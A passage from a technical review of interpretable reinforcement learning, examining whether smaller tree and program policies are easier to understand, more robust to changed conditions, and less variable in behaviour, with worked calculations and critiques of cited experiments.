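The closest evidence comes from research on memory. In *A Theory of Memory for Binary Sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) repeatedly played or showed adults a sequence built from two different items and asked them to detect occasional changes. People did better when the sequence had a short description in terms of repetitions and alternations. A person watching a controller could probably use the same kind of regularity.

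Regular behaviour, such as controller A's alternating pushes on Mountain Car, should help an observer who has only the past actions. It might make little difference to someone who also has the tree and the car's exact state.

A policy that always takes the same action is easy to predict, but predicting it is useless. In Qian and colleagues' experiments on MsPacman and RoadRunner, the networks trained with one algorithm behaved this way. Every distilled model that could be fitted matched them trivially, and Qian and colleagues rightly treat those results as uninformative. A user study would therefore need to set a minimum return for the policies it tests.

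### Choosing what to show people

People can also learn about a policy by watching it, but someone has to choose which episodes they see. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) presents REACT, a method that searches for starting positions from which a policy behaves in different ways. REACT keeps a set of ten episodes, changes and recombines their starting positions to produce new episodes, and favours those that differ from the ones already in the set.

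Three quantities determine how different an episode $\tau$ is. Local diversity, $D_l$, is the share of possible positions that the agent visits. Certainty, $C$, is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took. Global diversity, $D_g$, is the distance between the episode's path and the nearest path in the set $\mathcal T$. The score combines them:

$$F(\tau,\mathcal T)=D_g(\tau,\mathcal T)+\min_{t\in\mathcal T}\left\lVert\begin{pmatrix}D_l(\tau)\\ C(\tau)\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}D_l(t)\\ C(t)\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert.$$

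Suppose an episode covers 30% of the positions with a certainty of 0.9, and the most similar episode in the set covers the same share with a certainty of 0.5. The second term is then 0.4. The method therefore rewards an episode whose certainty differs from that of the episodes already in the set, whether that certainty is high or low.

On a small grid, with a policy whose training had been stopped early, REACT found starting positions from which the agent stood still. Random starting positions didn't always reveal this. A high return from the usual starting position would hide this kind of fault.

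Altmann and colleagues assess the sets of episodes mainly by a measure they call fidelity, which is higher when the episodes' returns differ more from their average. Elsewhere, fidelity usually means how often a distilled policy agrees with the original, as in the RoadRunner example. On the simple grid, their measure rose from about 0.35 with random starts to 0.75 with REACT, and on a grid with holes it rose from about 1.5 to just above 2. On a robot-arm task, REACT helped with a policy early in training but not with a fully trained one, which reached the target from almost anywhere.

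This evaluation relies on computed measures and plots, so it doesn't establish that viewers learn more from the chosen episodes. Varied episodes could mislead them. If an agent stands still from only two starting positions out of eighty and both appear among ten demonstrations, a viewer may conclude that it fails a fifth of the time. Labels showing how often each behaviour occurs would help prevent this mistake.

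The robot-arm result suggests a link with behavioural variability. When a policy behaves similarly from every starting point, there is less to show, so a few random episodes may be enough. An experiment could check whether people can then predict the policy better by showing them those episodes and asking what happens from a new starting point.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare policies that differ in only one respect. The drone controller described earlier makes this possible. Its chain of seven tests starts with the smallest tilt, so in still air it needs 1.82 tests per decision on average. Reversing the order of the tests leaves all the actions and all 15 nodes unchanged but raises the average to 6.57. If people are equally fast and accurate with both versions, node count is enough to describe the difficulty, but if they do better with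 the first, a measure of difficulty has to include more than node count.

Researchers could test how size affects understanding by adding branches for rare, extreme tilts, which would increase the node count but barely change the average path length. They should then ask people about single decisions and about the whole policy, for example whether it ever turns a motor off. Evidence from Piltaver and colleagues suggests that the extra branches would have little effect on questions about single decisions but much more on questions about the whole policy, because those require searching the whole tree.

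Variability needs a separate comparison between policies that have similar returns and sizes but differ in how regular their actions are. Some participants would see only a recording of the policy, and others would also see the tree. Both groups would predict the next action and then the rest of the episode. If regularity helps only the participants without the tree, it is a proxy for how easily people can supervise a policy by watching it, but a poor proxy for how easily they can read it.

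The experiment would have to be larger than the existing studies of policies. It would need about 290 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% correct at the 5% significance level. Qian and Zhao's 30 participants gave 120 answers in total, and answers from the same person are not independent. Participants should also say how confident they are, and some of the trees should contain a deliberate fault, such as a branch that tilts the drone further over. Placing the fault sometimes in a commonly used branch and sometimes in a rarely used one would show whether the trees people find easiest to follow are also the ones in which they notice mistakes.

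## Whether a simpler policy copes better with changed conditions

Supporters of small policies also claim that such policies keep working when conditions differ from those in training. If so, the number of nodes or parameters would be an easily computed proxy for robustness as well as readability.

A policy's size can affect its robustness only indirectly, by limiting which behaviours the policy can have or by changing which ones training tends to find. The return a policy loses under a disturbance depends only on which action it takes in each state, so two decision trees that always choose the same actions lose the same amount, however many nodes each has.

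### Why fewer parts might help

The usual argument is that a policy with few parts has little room to fit accidents of training. A standard bound from learning theory makes this precise. Suppose a task is deterministic apart from its starting position, returns lie between 0 and 1, and an algorithm tries every policy in a fixed set on the same $n$ random starting positions. If $b$ bits are enough to identify any policy in the set, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy's average return in training exceeds its true expected return by more than

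$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 starting positions and $\delta$ at 5%, policies that take 20 bits to describe can look better than they are by at most 0.09. For policies that take 2,000 bits, the limit is 0.83, which guarantees almost nothing. (It is only an upper limit, so the larger policies may still generalise well.)

The bound covers only new starting positions drawn in the same way as the old ones, not changes such as a heavier car or a noisier sensor. If every training track is wide, a short rule can work on new wide tracks and still fail on narrow ones. People usually conclude that a simpler policy copes better with changed conditions because it is less able to fit accidents of the training data. That argument supports only the weaker claim that it copes better with new cases drawn in the same way as the training cases.

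The other argument is that people can check small policies formally. For their 769-node Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues calculated a safety margin, which is how far the observed state can move before the tree changes its action. A solver finds the nearest state that leads to each leaf with a different action, and the smallest of these distances is the margin. At five random states the margins ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took just under 2.9 seconds to compute. For a network that played the same game, a leading verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states and timed out after an hour at the fifth, even though it located the margin much less precisely. A 7,967-node tree with the same score as the smaller one took 36 to 40 seconds per state, roughly thirteen times as long for ten times the nodes.

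### Easy to check is not the same as safe

A policy that is quick to check can still fail the check. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues' extracted tree earned a perfect return, which only required keeping the pole from falling. But the tree was not stable, meaning that it did not bring the system back to rest at its target, and neither was the network it copied. To get a stable controller, they changed the teacher to a classical control method with stability guarantees and put a linear formula in each leaf. The new tree had three nodes, and they could prove it stable near the upright position.

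König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, found the same gap between return and safety over longer runs. Their verifier starts with a box containing every possible starting state. It splits the box at the tree's cutoffs so that each piece receives a single action, moves each piece forward one step, and repeats. On CartPole, none of the trees with near-maximal return passed for the full 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Because the boxes slightly overestimate where the system can go, passing proves that a tree is safe in the model, but a tree that fails may also be safe.

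Larger trees cut the boxes into more pieces, so they take more work to verify. König and colleagues also tested pruned versions of their trees, which had fewer nodes but chose the same actions, and found no evidence that pruning affected the results.

Training on the failures did help. The verifier traces each failure back to the states that led to it, and VESPA starts half of its further training episodes there. On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. On a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, 53 of 60 runs turned a tree that failed verification into one that provably reaches the flag within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. The tree structure made these repairs practical because it allowed the verifier to find the failures. The benefit comes from using the verifier during training, so a small tree that nobody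 has verified doesn't have it.

A proof also holds only for the conditions it assumes. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports that its guarantees assume agents placed uniformly at random, as in training. If the agents start in a cluster or near a boundary, the guarantees no longer apply, and the verification has to be rerun with the new starting positions. The same is true if mass or friction changes.

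### Programs on unfamiliar tracks and grids

The most influential evidence for the claim came from policies written as short programs. Between 2018 and 2021, several papers reported that these programs kept working on unfamiliar problems where neural networks failed. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) re-examines four of these papers to check whether the networks were tested fairly.

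Two of the papers used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their programs switch between simple feedback formulas that set the controls from recent sensor readings. The programs drove safely on new tracks, while the networks were faster on the training track and crashed on the others. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs survived because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with the reward

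$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. When the car points straight along the track, this reduces to $V(\beta-|d|)$. In the original reward $\beta$ is 1, so driving faster earns more whenever the car is within 1 unit of the centre line. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it earns more only within half a unit, and further out it costs reward.

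The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. Each percentage is the share of networks that finished on a new track, out of those that had learned to finish on the training track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
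| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

Networks can evidently generalise on these tracks without being turned into programs. However, the percentages overstate their success because they cover only the networks that learned to finish. On G-Track-1, 13 of 30 cautious networks did so, and on Aalborg 4 of 15 did, so the "100%" there refers to four networks. The figures for the original reward come from an earlier paper, and the two sets of networks may differ in more than the reward.

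Speed doesn't fully explain the results either. On G-Track-1 the program was only 7 seconds slower than the networks that later crashed, and 16 seconds faster than the cautious ones, yet it finished on both new tracks every time. Testing a network trained to lap in about 1:01 would show whether the program has an advantage beyond its pace.

Another of the papers used Karel, a set of tasks in which a robot moves around a grid, turning and picking up markers. Policies were trained on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells and tested on grids of 100×100. The original networks either received the whole grid, or received only the neighbouring cells and used an LSTM, a type of network with a built-in memory. Rajabpour and colleagues replaced them with a plain network that received only the robot's last action and the four yes-or-no facts available to the programs, such as whether the cell ahead is clear.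 The last action helps distinguish situations that otherwise look identical. On a staircase, for example, the neighbouring cells can be the same whether the robot is going up or down.

Each entry below gives the average return on the small grids and then on the large one.

| Task | Program | Network that sees the whole grid | Plain network, local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
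| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The plain network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two more, but every policy failed on Harvester. The local view explains much of this. A large maze looks the same as a small one to a robot that sees only the next cell, and "follow the right-hand wall" works in both. A network that sees the whole grid gets an input unlike any in its training.

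The last paper was about getting a car out of a parking space. Its programs are small state machines. One might drive forward and left until the car in front is too close, then back and right, and repeat until the way is clear. Training used gaps of 12 to 13.5 units between the parked cars, and testing used gaps of 11 to 12. The programs' success rate fell from 26% to 16%, and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. The programs were far more robust if robustness is measured by how much return is lost, but the success rates in the tighter gaps were so close that there would be almost no reason to prefer either controller there.

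Two of the 30 programs solved every test position, and none of the 15 networks did. Rajabpour and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs generalise better. But if networks succeeded at the same rate, one in fifteen, there would still be a 36% chance that none of the 15 would succeed.

### Which changes were about structure

In TORCS, the new reward changed behaviour by making the cars more cautious. In Karel, the local view and the last action were changes to the inputs. The only structural change was the switch to a plain network in Karel, which was made together with the change of inputs, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

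One comparison suggests that generalisation depends partly on a policy's structure. In the Karel maze, the LSTM had the same local view as the plain network and also solved the small mazes perfectly, but its return fell to 0.04 on the large maze. The plain network had its last action as an extra input, which might account for part of the difference. On most of the other tasks, the LSTM hardly learned the small version, so its failures there are evidence of difficulty in training more than of poor generalisation.

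Rajabpour and colleagues think the standard tasks are too easy to reveal any advantage programs may have, because none requires something that is hard for networks to learn. They propose SparseMaze, a maze with wide corridors and few walls, where following a wall no longer works and the agent has to keep track of where it has been. A program can do this with a queue, a list that returns items in the order they were added.

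A network with a memory, trained on 20×20 mazes, scored 0.09 on mazes of that size and 0.11 on 100×100 mazes. FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes and repeatedly improves code, produced a program after 21 rounds. The program used breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores the maze outwards from the start, and scored 1.00 on both sizes.

The scores make this demonstration look stronger than it is. Rajabpour and colleagues describe the task as one for an agent that senses only the cells around it, but the winning program reads the full map of walls and the goal's position. Their own main criticism of earlier work was that it gave programs and networks different inputs. The language model had also very probably seen breadth-first search many times in its training data, and the result comes from a single run.

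Even taken at face value, SparseMaze doesn't support a preference for *small* policies. The program that works, breadth-first search, takes dozens of lines, whereas following a wall takes only a few. Having a queue in its language helps breadth-first search generalise.

### When the shortest rule relies on a coincidence

A small policy has to leave out some information, and training may lead it to keep the wrong parts. For example, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that list the objects on the screen, compute relations between them, such as distances, and then choose an action with a decision tree. When they read the tree for Atari Pong, they found that it compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's and made little use of the ball.

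This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may even be the more reliable guide.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, though it still played. The tree agents and ordinary deep networks that learned from the pixels both fell to the level of random play. Both had learned the same shortcut, so the trees' readability did not prevent the failure.

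Counting nodes couldn't have revealed the problem. "Move up if the opponent's paddle is higher than yours" and "move up if the ball is higher than yours" each need one test. They earn nearly the same return in the ordinary game, but only the second still works when the opponent disappears. A policy that followed the opponent and switched to the ball when the opponent was missing would also work, but it would need more tests, so a penalty on size would count against it.

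Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agents could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. In the ordinary game they scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent's position, so the change did not measurably hurt performance. As in Karel, removing an input made the policy more robust, but someone had to know which input to remove. If the ball had been removed instead, the agent would have had only the coincidence to rely on.

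The tree did make the fault easier to find. Maps of which pixels mattered to the deep networks highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested that the networks were playing sensibly, but the path through the tree showed exactly which comparison was at fault. People found this fault by reading the tree, whereas a solver had found the one in Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong controller.

### Simplified Atari games

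A follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), extended this test to many more games by altering the memory of Atari games while they ran, mostly to make them easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. About 130 people also played 15 of the games, and they did better on the variation than on the original in 13.

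Trained agents usually did worse when the games were changed. Across about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent lost a significant share of its score. The tree agents lost the least, 20% overall. IMPALA, which used a more complex network than most of the others, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study, but its average score across all the variations was above human level.

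As with the parked cars, the ranking depends on the measure. The tree agents look best when judged by how little their performance drops, while IMPALA does very well when judged by how well it plays after the change.

Trees and pixel-based networks also differ in their inputs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of structure. The trees receive a list of objects, so a change of colour hardly affects them. Networks that received object lists were similarly insensitive to colour. When the gameplay changed, both trees and object-based networks performed much worse on most games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that giving agents object-based inputs helps but isn't enough.

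### Simple imitators can drift away from the expert

A policy's own mistakes can also change the conditions it faces. If it learned by copying an expert, each small mistake takes it to a state slightly different from those the expert visited, where its next mistake may be larger.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove how bad this can get for simple policies, meaning those that choose an action from the current state alone and vary it smoothly with the state. Such a policy may be deterministic or add random noise, as long as the noise has the same distribution in every state. The learner sees only recordings of the expert, doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and can't practise on it.

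For such policies, there are tasks on which

$$\text{error when running} \;\ge\; e^{cH}\times\text{error on the expert's data},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $c$ is a positive constant. On the right-hand side is the best error that any learning method could achieve on the expert's data. The tasks look harmless. The expert is itself smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, so a disturbance dies away both when the expert is in control and when nobody acts at all.

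A simpler calculation than the one in the proof shows how quickly a small deviation can grow exponentially. If a deviation of 0.001 grows by 10% per step because the imitator reacts to it slightly wrongly, it reaches about 0.12 after 50 steps and about 13.8 after 100.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any simple policy that copies the expert's actions destabilises one of the two systems.

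Action chunking avoids the result because the policy no longer depends on the current state alone. It selects the next several actions from one observation of the state and carries them out before observing again. In between, it can't react wrongly to its own deviations, and the system's natural stability has time to shrink them. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, avoid the result differently. The form of their randomness can vary with the state, so where the recordings leave two different reactions possible, such a policy can produce one of them instead of a compromise between them.

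In a simulation of one of these difficult systems, plain copying accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Doing nothing produced larger errors at first, but they didn't grow, and they ended up smaller than those of every learned policy. Policies that the theorem doesn't cover aren't guaranteed to succeed either. For a broader class of smooth random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error still either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with extra data than the error on the expert's recordings.

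This is a good argument against assuming that the simplest policy is the safest, but it doesn't depend on the policy's size. A linear policy with nine parameters and a smooth network with millions can both meet the theorem's condition. A decision tree with a fixed action in each leaf doesn't meet it, because its action changes abruptly at each cutoff. The theorem therefore can't be used to rank a small tree against a large one.

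The data can matter more than the form of the policy. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain copying works well if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings cover a wide enough range of states. VIPER avoids the problem differently, by also training on the states that the new tree reaches. But if the system is unstable without control, recordings alone can be insufficient, whatever the type of policy.

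### What a decisive experiment would need

No published experiment seems to have disturbed tree or formula policies of several sizes and compared how much return they lost. The nearest results concern single policies or networks. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a tiny network with two layers and four units. Its return fell from 200 to 105 when an adversary could shift its observations by just 0.075. This shows that a very small policy can be fragile, but without a larger network for comparison, it doesn't show whether size mattered. In Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues' study of chaotic systems, losses under noise tracked the magnitude of a network's weights, not their number.

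Kohler and colleagues already have most of the policies that such an experiment needs. They fitted ordinary and oblique trees at five size settings from 4 to 128 nodes, and networks with two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units each. They didn't relate the policies' size to losses under disturbance.

The policies should earn similar returns before any disturbance, which limits the choice of task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, the initial tree for half-cheetah earned 5,023 against 8,898 for the network it copied, so comparing how much return each loses under a disturbance would mean little. On Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, both earned 355.

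Comparing only policies with similar returns introduces its own bias. If one in fifty 4-node trees performs well enough to include, but half of the 128-node trees do, the small trees in the experiment are exceptional for their size and may also be unusually robust. Researchers should therefore report how many policies of each size they rejected.

All the policies should also receive the same inputs and be trained with the same method, since the Karel results show how much inputs can matter. The disturbance procedure in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) would work unchanged. Like You and colleagues' tests, it covers observation noise, action noise and changes in body mass. Noise alone wouldn't have exposed the Pong agents, so the experiment also needs a test that removes one input at a time.

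The number of policies matters more than the number of episodes, because the question is about policies in general. If lost return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among policies of the same size, a study would need about 63 policies of each size to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between sizes.

Smaller policies could even cope worse with changed conditions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the number of leaves in a tree determines how many different forces it can apply to a cart, so a tree lets the pole move around the upright position where a network would hold it still. If fewer leaves mean wider movements, a small tree will already be closer to dropping the pole when a push arrives. Researchers could check this by recording the largest angle the pole reaches before any disturbance. They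 should also record speed, because a policy that moves slowly may survive for that reason alone.

The experiment should include some pairs of trees that differ in size but take identical actions, like König and colleagues' pruned and unpruned versions. Under the same random noise, both trees in a pair must lose the same amount of return, so any difference would mean the test has an error.

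## Whether a policy's structure predicts how varied its behaviour is

Counting a policy's nodes can't always replace running the policy to find out how varied its behaviour is. In Mountain Car, swapping the two leaves of controller A turned a policy that changed its action at every step into one that never changed it, while every static count stayed the same.

Researchers who evolve robot controllers have long had to deal with the gap between a controller's structure and its behaviour. *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* distinguishes three spaces: the genotypes that the algorithm searches, the controllers and bodies, and the behaviours. The aim is to compare behaviours using only sensor and motor values. Two controllers with nearly identical wiring can therefore count as very different if those values differ enough.

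An evolutionary algorithm can also treat the complexity of behaviour as a separate objective. It compresses each policy's recorded actions and keeps every policy that no other policy beats on both return and compressed length. Suppose three policies earn returns of 100, 90 and 80, and their actions compress to 40, 20 and 30 bytes. The algorithm drops the third, because the second earns more with simpler actions. It keeps the first two, because the first earns 10 more points of return but its compressed actions are 20 bytes longer. LZ-SAC, by contrast, requires someone to choose how heavily to penalise complexity before training starts.

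### What structure does limit

A deterministic tree with $L$ leaves can output at most $L$ different actions, so the entropy of its actions can't exceed $\log_2 L$, which is 1 bit for two leaves and 3 bits for eight. This limit doesn't depend on the order of the actions, so a tree with two leaves can still switch actions at every step.

There is a stronger theoretical link between a policy's structure and its behaviour. In a simulator without noise, a program can reproduce all of a policy's actions if it contains the policy, the simulator, the starting state and the number of steps. Stefansson and Johansson defined execution complexity as the length of the shortest program that prints the actions, so it is at most the combined length of those four descriptions plus a small constant. A small policy in a simple simulator therefore has a low execution complexity, even if its actions look irregular.

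Lempel-Ziv compression can miss this kind of simplicity, because a simple rule in a chaotic system can produce a sequence that rarely repeats. On a real machine, noise also adds new information at every step, and the policy's actions may depend on it.

### Linear regions in neural networks

Many neural networks divide the states into regions, much as a decision tree divides them among its leaves. In these networks, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, in which case the unit is on, and zero otherwise. A set of states in which the same units are on is called a linear region, because the whole network applies a single linear formula throughout it.

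For example, a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,x-1)$, could output the first unit minus twice the second. The output is 0 when $x$ is below 0, $x$ when it is between 0 and 1, and $2-x$ when it is above 1, so the network has three linear regions. Its slope changes at each boundary, but its output doesn't jump the way a tree's action can at a cutoff.

Cohan, Kim and colleagues, in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted how many regions a policy passes through as it runs. They joined each state to the next with a straight line and calculated where each unit switches along it. If the path has length $L$ and crosses region boundaries $R$ times, and the network has $N$ units, the region density is

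$$\rho = \frac{R}{N L}.$$

A policy with 64 units, a density of 0.015 and a path length of 20,000 would make 19,200 crossings. Doubling either the number of units or the path length would double the number of crossings.

Cohan and colleagues trained networks of 18 sizes, with 32 to 192 units, on four simulated movement tasks, with five training runs for each. They tested whether training packs more regions into the states that the policy visits often, where smaller regions would allow finer control. They recorded the path of a finished cheetah policy and counted how many regions earlier versions of the network had along that path. The count rose by only about 50% during training, and the density of regions was similar along paths produced by random actions.

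The results were different along each version's own path. The early policies covered little distance, and their paths grew much longer as they learned to run. Crossings per episode rose steeply, but crossings per unit of length fell. Most of the increase therefore came from the cheetah moving through more states, and much less came from a finer division of those states.

The number of units does predict roughly how many boundaries a network crosses on a given path. The density of crossings per unit varied by no more than about 30% between network sizes, so doubling the units roughly doubles the crossings. But a crossing only changes which formula applies, and neighbouring formulas can be almost identical. A large network may cross thousands of boundaries while its actions follow a smooth curve, so the number of crossings is a poor guide to how much the actions vary.

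The training method also matters. When Cohan and colleagues trained networks to imitate finished cheetah policies, the density didn't show the same general increase, and the networks made far fewer crossings. Their shorter paths explain part of the difference, but their density was also lower. Cohan and colleagues suggest this may be because a network trained by trial and error keeps divisions formed during early exploration. Most of their tasks involved a repeated gait, but density also rose gradually in a lunar lander task, which has none.

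### A simpler controller with busier behaviour

Simplifying a policy can make its behaviour more erratic. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* starts with a network that balances a pole on a cart by applying any force between −3 and 3. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units each and 67,329 parameters in total. The paper distils it into a tree of depth 7, which can have at most 127 tests. The tree also receives an extra feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so a single test can depend on both.

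The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes and earned the same return as the network. The return doesn't measure how a policy balances the pole, because the task gives one point for every step the pole stays up. The network held the pole almost still with small forces, whereas the tree kept reversing the direction of its force, which engineers call chattering, and the pole swung between two angles without settling.

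A short calculation shows why a tree has to do this. Suppose holding the pole in place requires a steady force of 0.02, but the tree's nearest leaves output only +0.3 and −0.3. A network can output 0.02 directly, but the tree can produce that average only by pushing in the positive direction 53% of the time and in the negative direction 47% of the time.

The evidence for the size of the effect is weak. The paper shows the chattering in a plot but doesn't give its frequency. It puts the swing at about ±0.5 radians, but an episode ends if the pole passes ±0.209 radians, so the two figures can't both be right. It also claims that the bounded swing mathematically proves the controller stable, but fifty successful simulations can't prove stability.

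The tree chatters because each leaf has a fixed action. The three-node cart-pole controller that Bastani and colleagues proved stable has a linear formula in each leaf, so it can adjust its force smoothly despite being much smaller. Among trees with fixed actions, a smaller tree has fewer forces to choose from and will probably chatter more. For these trees, variability may therefore rise as node count falls, but one tree on one task isn't enough to tell how common this is. The paper suggests smoothing the tree's output with a filter, which would reduce wear on a real motor.

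### Simple controllers with rich behaviour

A very simple controller can also produce behaviour that looks complicated. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) gives the example of Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, in which a few wires connect the sensors to the motors. An observer who couldn't see the wiring would call their behaviour complex. Tad McGeer's passive walker is a more extreme case, a pair of mechanical legs with no controller that walks down a slope using only gravity.

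In both cases the body and its surroundings produce much of the movement. Montúfar and colleagues asked how large a controller has to be given this contribution. Many policies produce the same movement because they differ only in situations that never arise or in actions that have the same effect, and a controller doesn't need any capacity to represent those differences.

They worked this out for a type of network with one layer of hidden units. If the robot meets $|\mathcal S|$ different sensor readings, and changes to the policy can alter what happens in $d$ independent ways, then the network can produce the behaviour when its number of hidden units $m$ satisfies

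$$m \ge |\mathcal S| + d - 1.$$

They tested the formula on a simulated six-legged robot. Its sensors allow $16^{12}$ combinations of readings, or about 280 trillion, but 63 of those combinations made up 80% of the ones recorded while it walked. With $d$ estimated at 3, the formula gives 65 hidden units.

Montúfar and colleagues then trained 100 controllers at every size from 1 to 100 hidden units and ran each one ten times. At each size they kept the longest distance covered in 30 seconds. The best controllers came close to the original gait's 20.6 metres at around 65 units, as predicted. The best of 1,000 runs shows what is possible at a given size, but typical training results may be much worse. The prediction also depends on the 80% cutoff, which they chose by judgement but before seeing the results.

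Montúfar and colleagues state that they don't measure the complexity of behaviour. Their formula still connects controller size with one kind of variability, the number of different situations the robot meets. A regular gait keeps that number low, so a small controller is enough. But a small controller doesn't guarantee a low number, because the robot may meet a huge number of situations on rough ground. Even the passive walker, which has no policy to change, would move less regularly on a bumpy slope.

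### Separating the policy from its surroundings

Variability measured during a run reflects both the policy and the task. One way to separate them is with a policy graph, in which each node is a simplified state and each arrow shows how often the agent takes a certain action and ends up in a certain next state. Building the graph requires only recordings of the agent, so the method works for both neural networks and decision trees.

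Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, split the uncertainty at each node $s$ into two parts, $H(s) = H_a(s) + H_w(s)$, where

$$\begin{aligned}
H_a(s) &= -\sum_a P(a\mid s)\log_2 P(a\mid s),\\
H_w(s) &= -\sum_a P(a\mid s)\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\log_2 P(s'\mid s,a).
\end{aligned}$$

Action entropy, $H_a$, is the uncertainty about what the agent will do. World entropy, $H_w$, is the uncertainty about the next state once the action is known.

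Consider a delivery robot that moves between dry and wet floor.

| Floor | What the robot does | What happens next | Action entropy | World entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Drives fast or slowly, equally often | Fast leads to wet floor, slow stays on dry floor | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Wet | Always drives slowly | Dry or wet floor, equally likely | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The total entropy is 1 bit on either floor. It comes entirely from the policy on the dry floor and entirely from the surroundings on the wet floor. The robot spends half its time on each floor, so the policy and the surroundings each contribute 0.5 bits on average.

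Now suppose the wet patches shrink, so that the robot always gets from wet floor to dry floor in one step. The world entropy falls to zero. The robot now spends two-thirds of its time on dry floor, and its average action entropy rises from 0.5 to 0.67 bits, although the policy hasn't changed. The split removes the randomness of the surroundings from the measure, but it can't remove their influence on which states the robot visits.

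Some researchers avoid this by averaging over the nodes without weighting them by visits. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that this can be preferable when critical decisions come in unlikely states. An unweighted average also gives a state that the policy almost never visits as much influence as one it visits constantly.

The result also depends on the choice of simplified states. With few nodes, the next state is usually easier to predict, but each node covers situations in which the agent acts differently, so the action entropy tends to rise. Controller A's action on Mountain Car depends only on the sign of the velocity. If the graph recorded position in broad bands and left out velocity, all 12 of A's steps could fall into one node, and its action entropy would be 1 bit. Adding the sign of the velocity would reduce the entropy to zero. This measure can compare two policies only if their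 graphs use the same simplified states.

### Trying to measure the task itself

If a reliable measure of task difficulty existed, researchers could use it to adjust comparisons between tasks. Policy information capacity (PIC) is one candidate. It draws the weights of many networks at random, runs the networks without training them, and calculates the mutual information between weights and return:

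$$I(R;\Theta)=H(R)-\mathbb E_\theta\big[H(R\mid\Theta=\theta)\big].$$

If the choice of weights strongly affects the return $R$, PIC is high and the task is supposed to be easy. A related measure, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), replaces the return with whether the policy behaved optimally.

Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, checked both measures on tasks whose order of difficulty they already knew. A robot arm with one or two links had to reach a target. A second joint makes an arm harder to control, and a longer link magnifies errors in the joint's angle. Rewards were either dense, giving the arm feedback on its distance from the target at every step, or sparse, taking away a point for every step on which it was more than 5 centimetres away.

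| Arm | PIC, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC × 1,000, dense | POIC × 1,000, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 0.085 | 2.628 | 1.958 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 0.071 | 4.105 | 1.197 |
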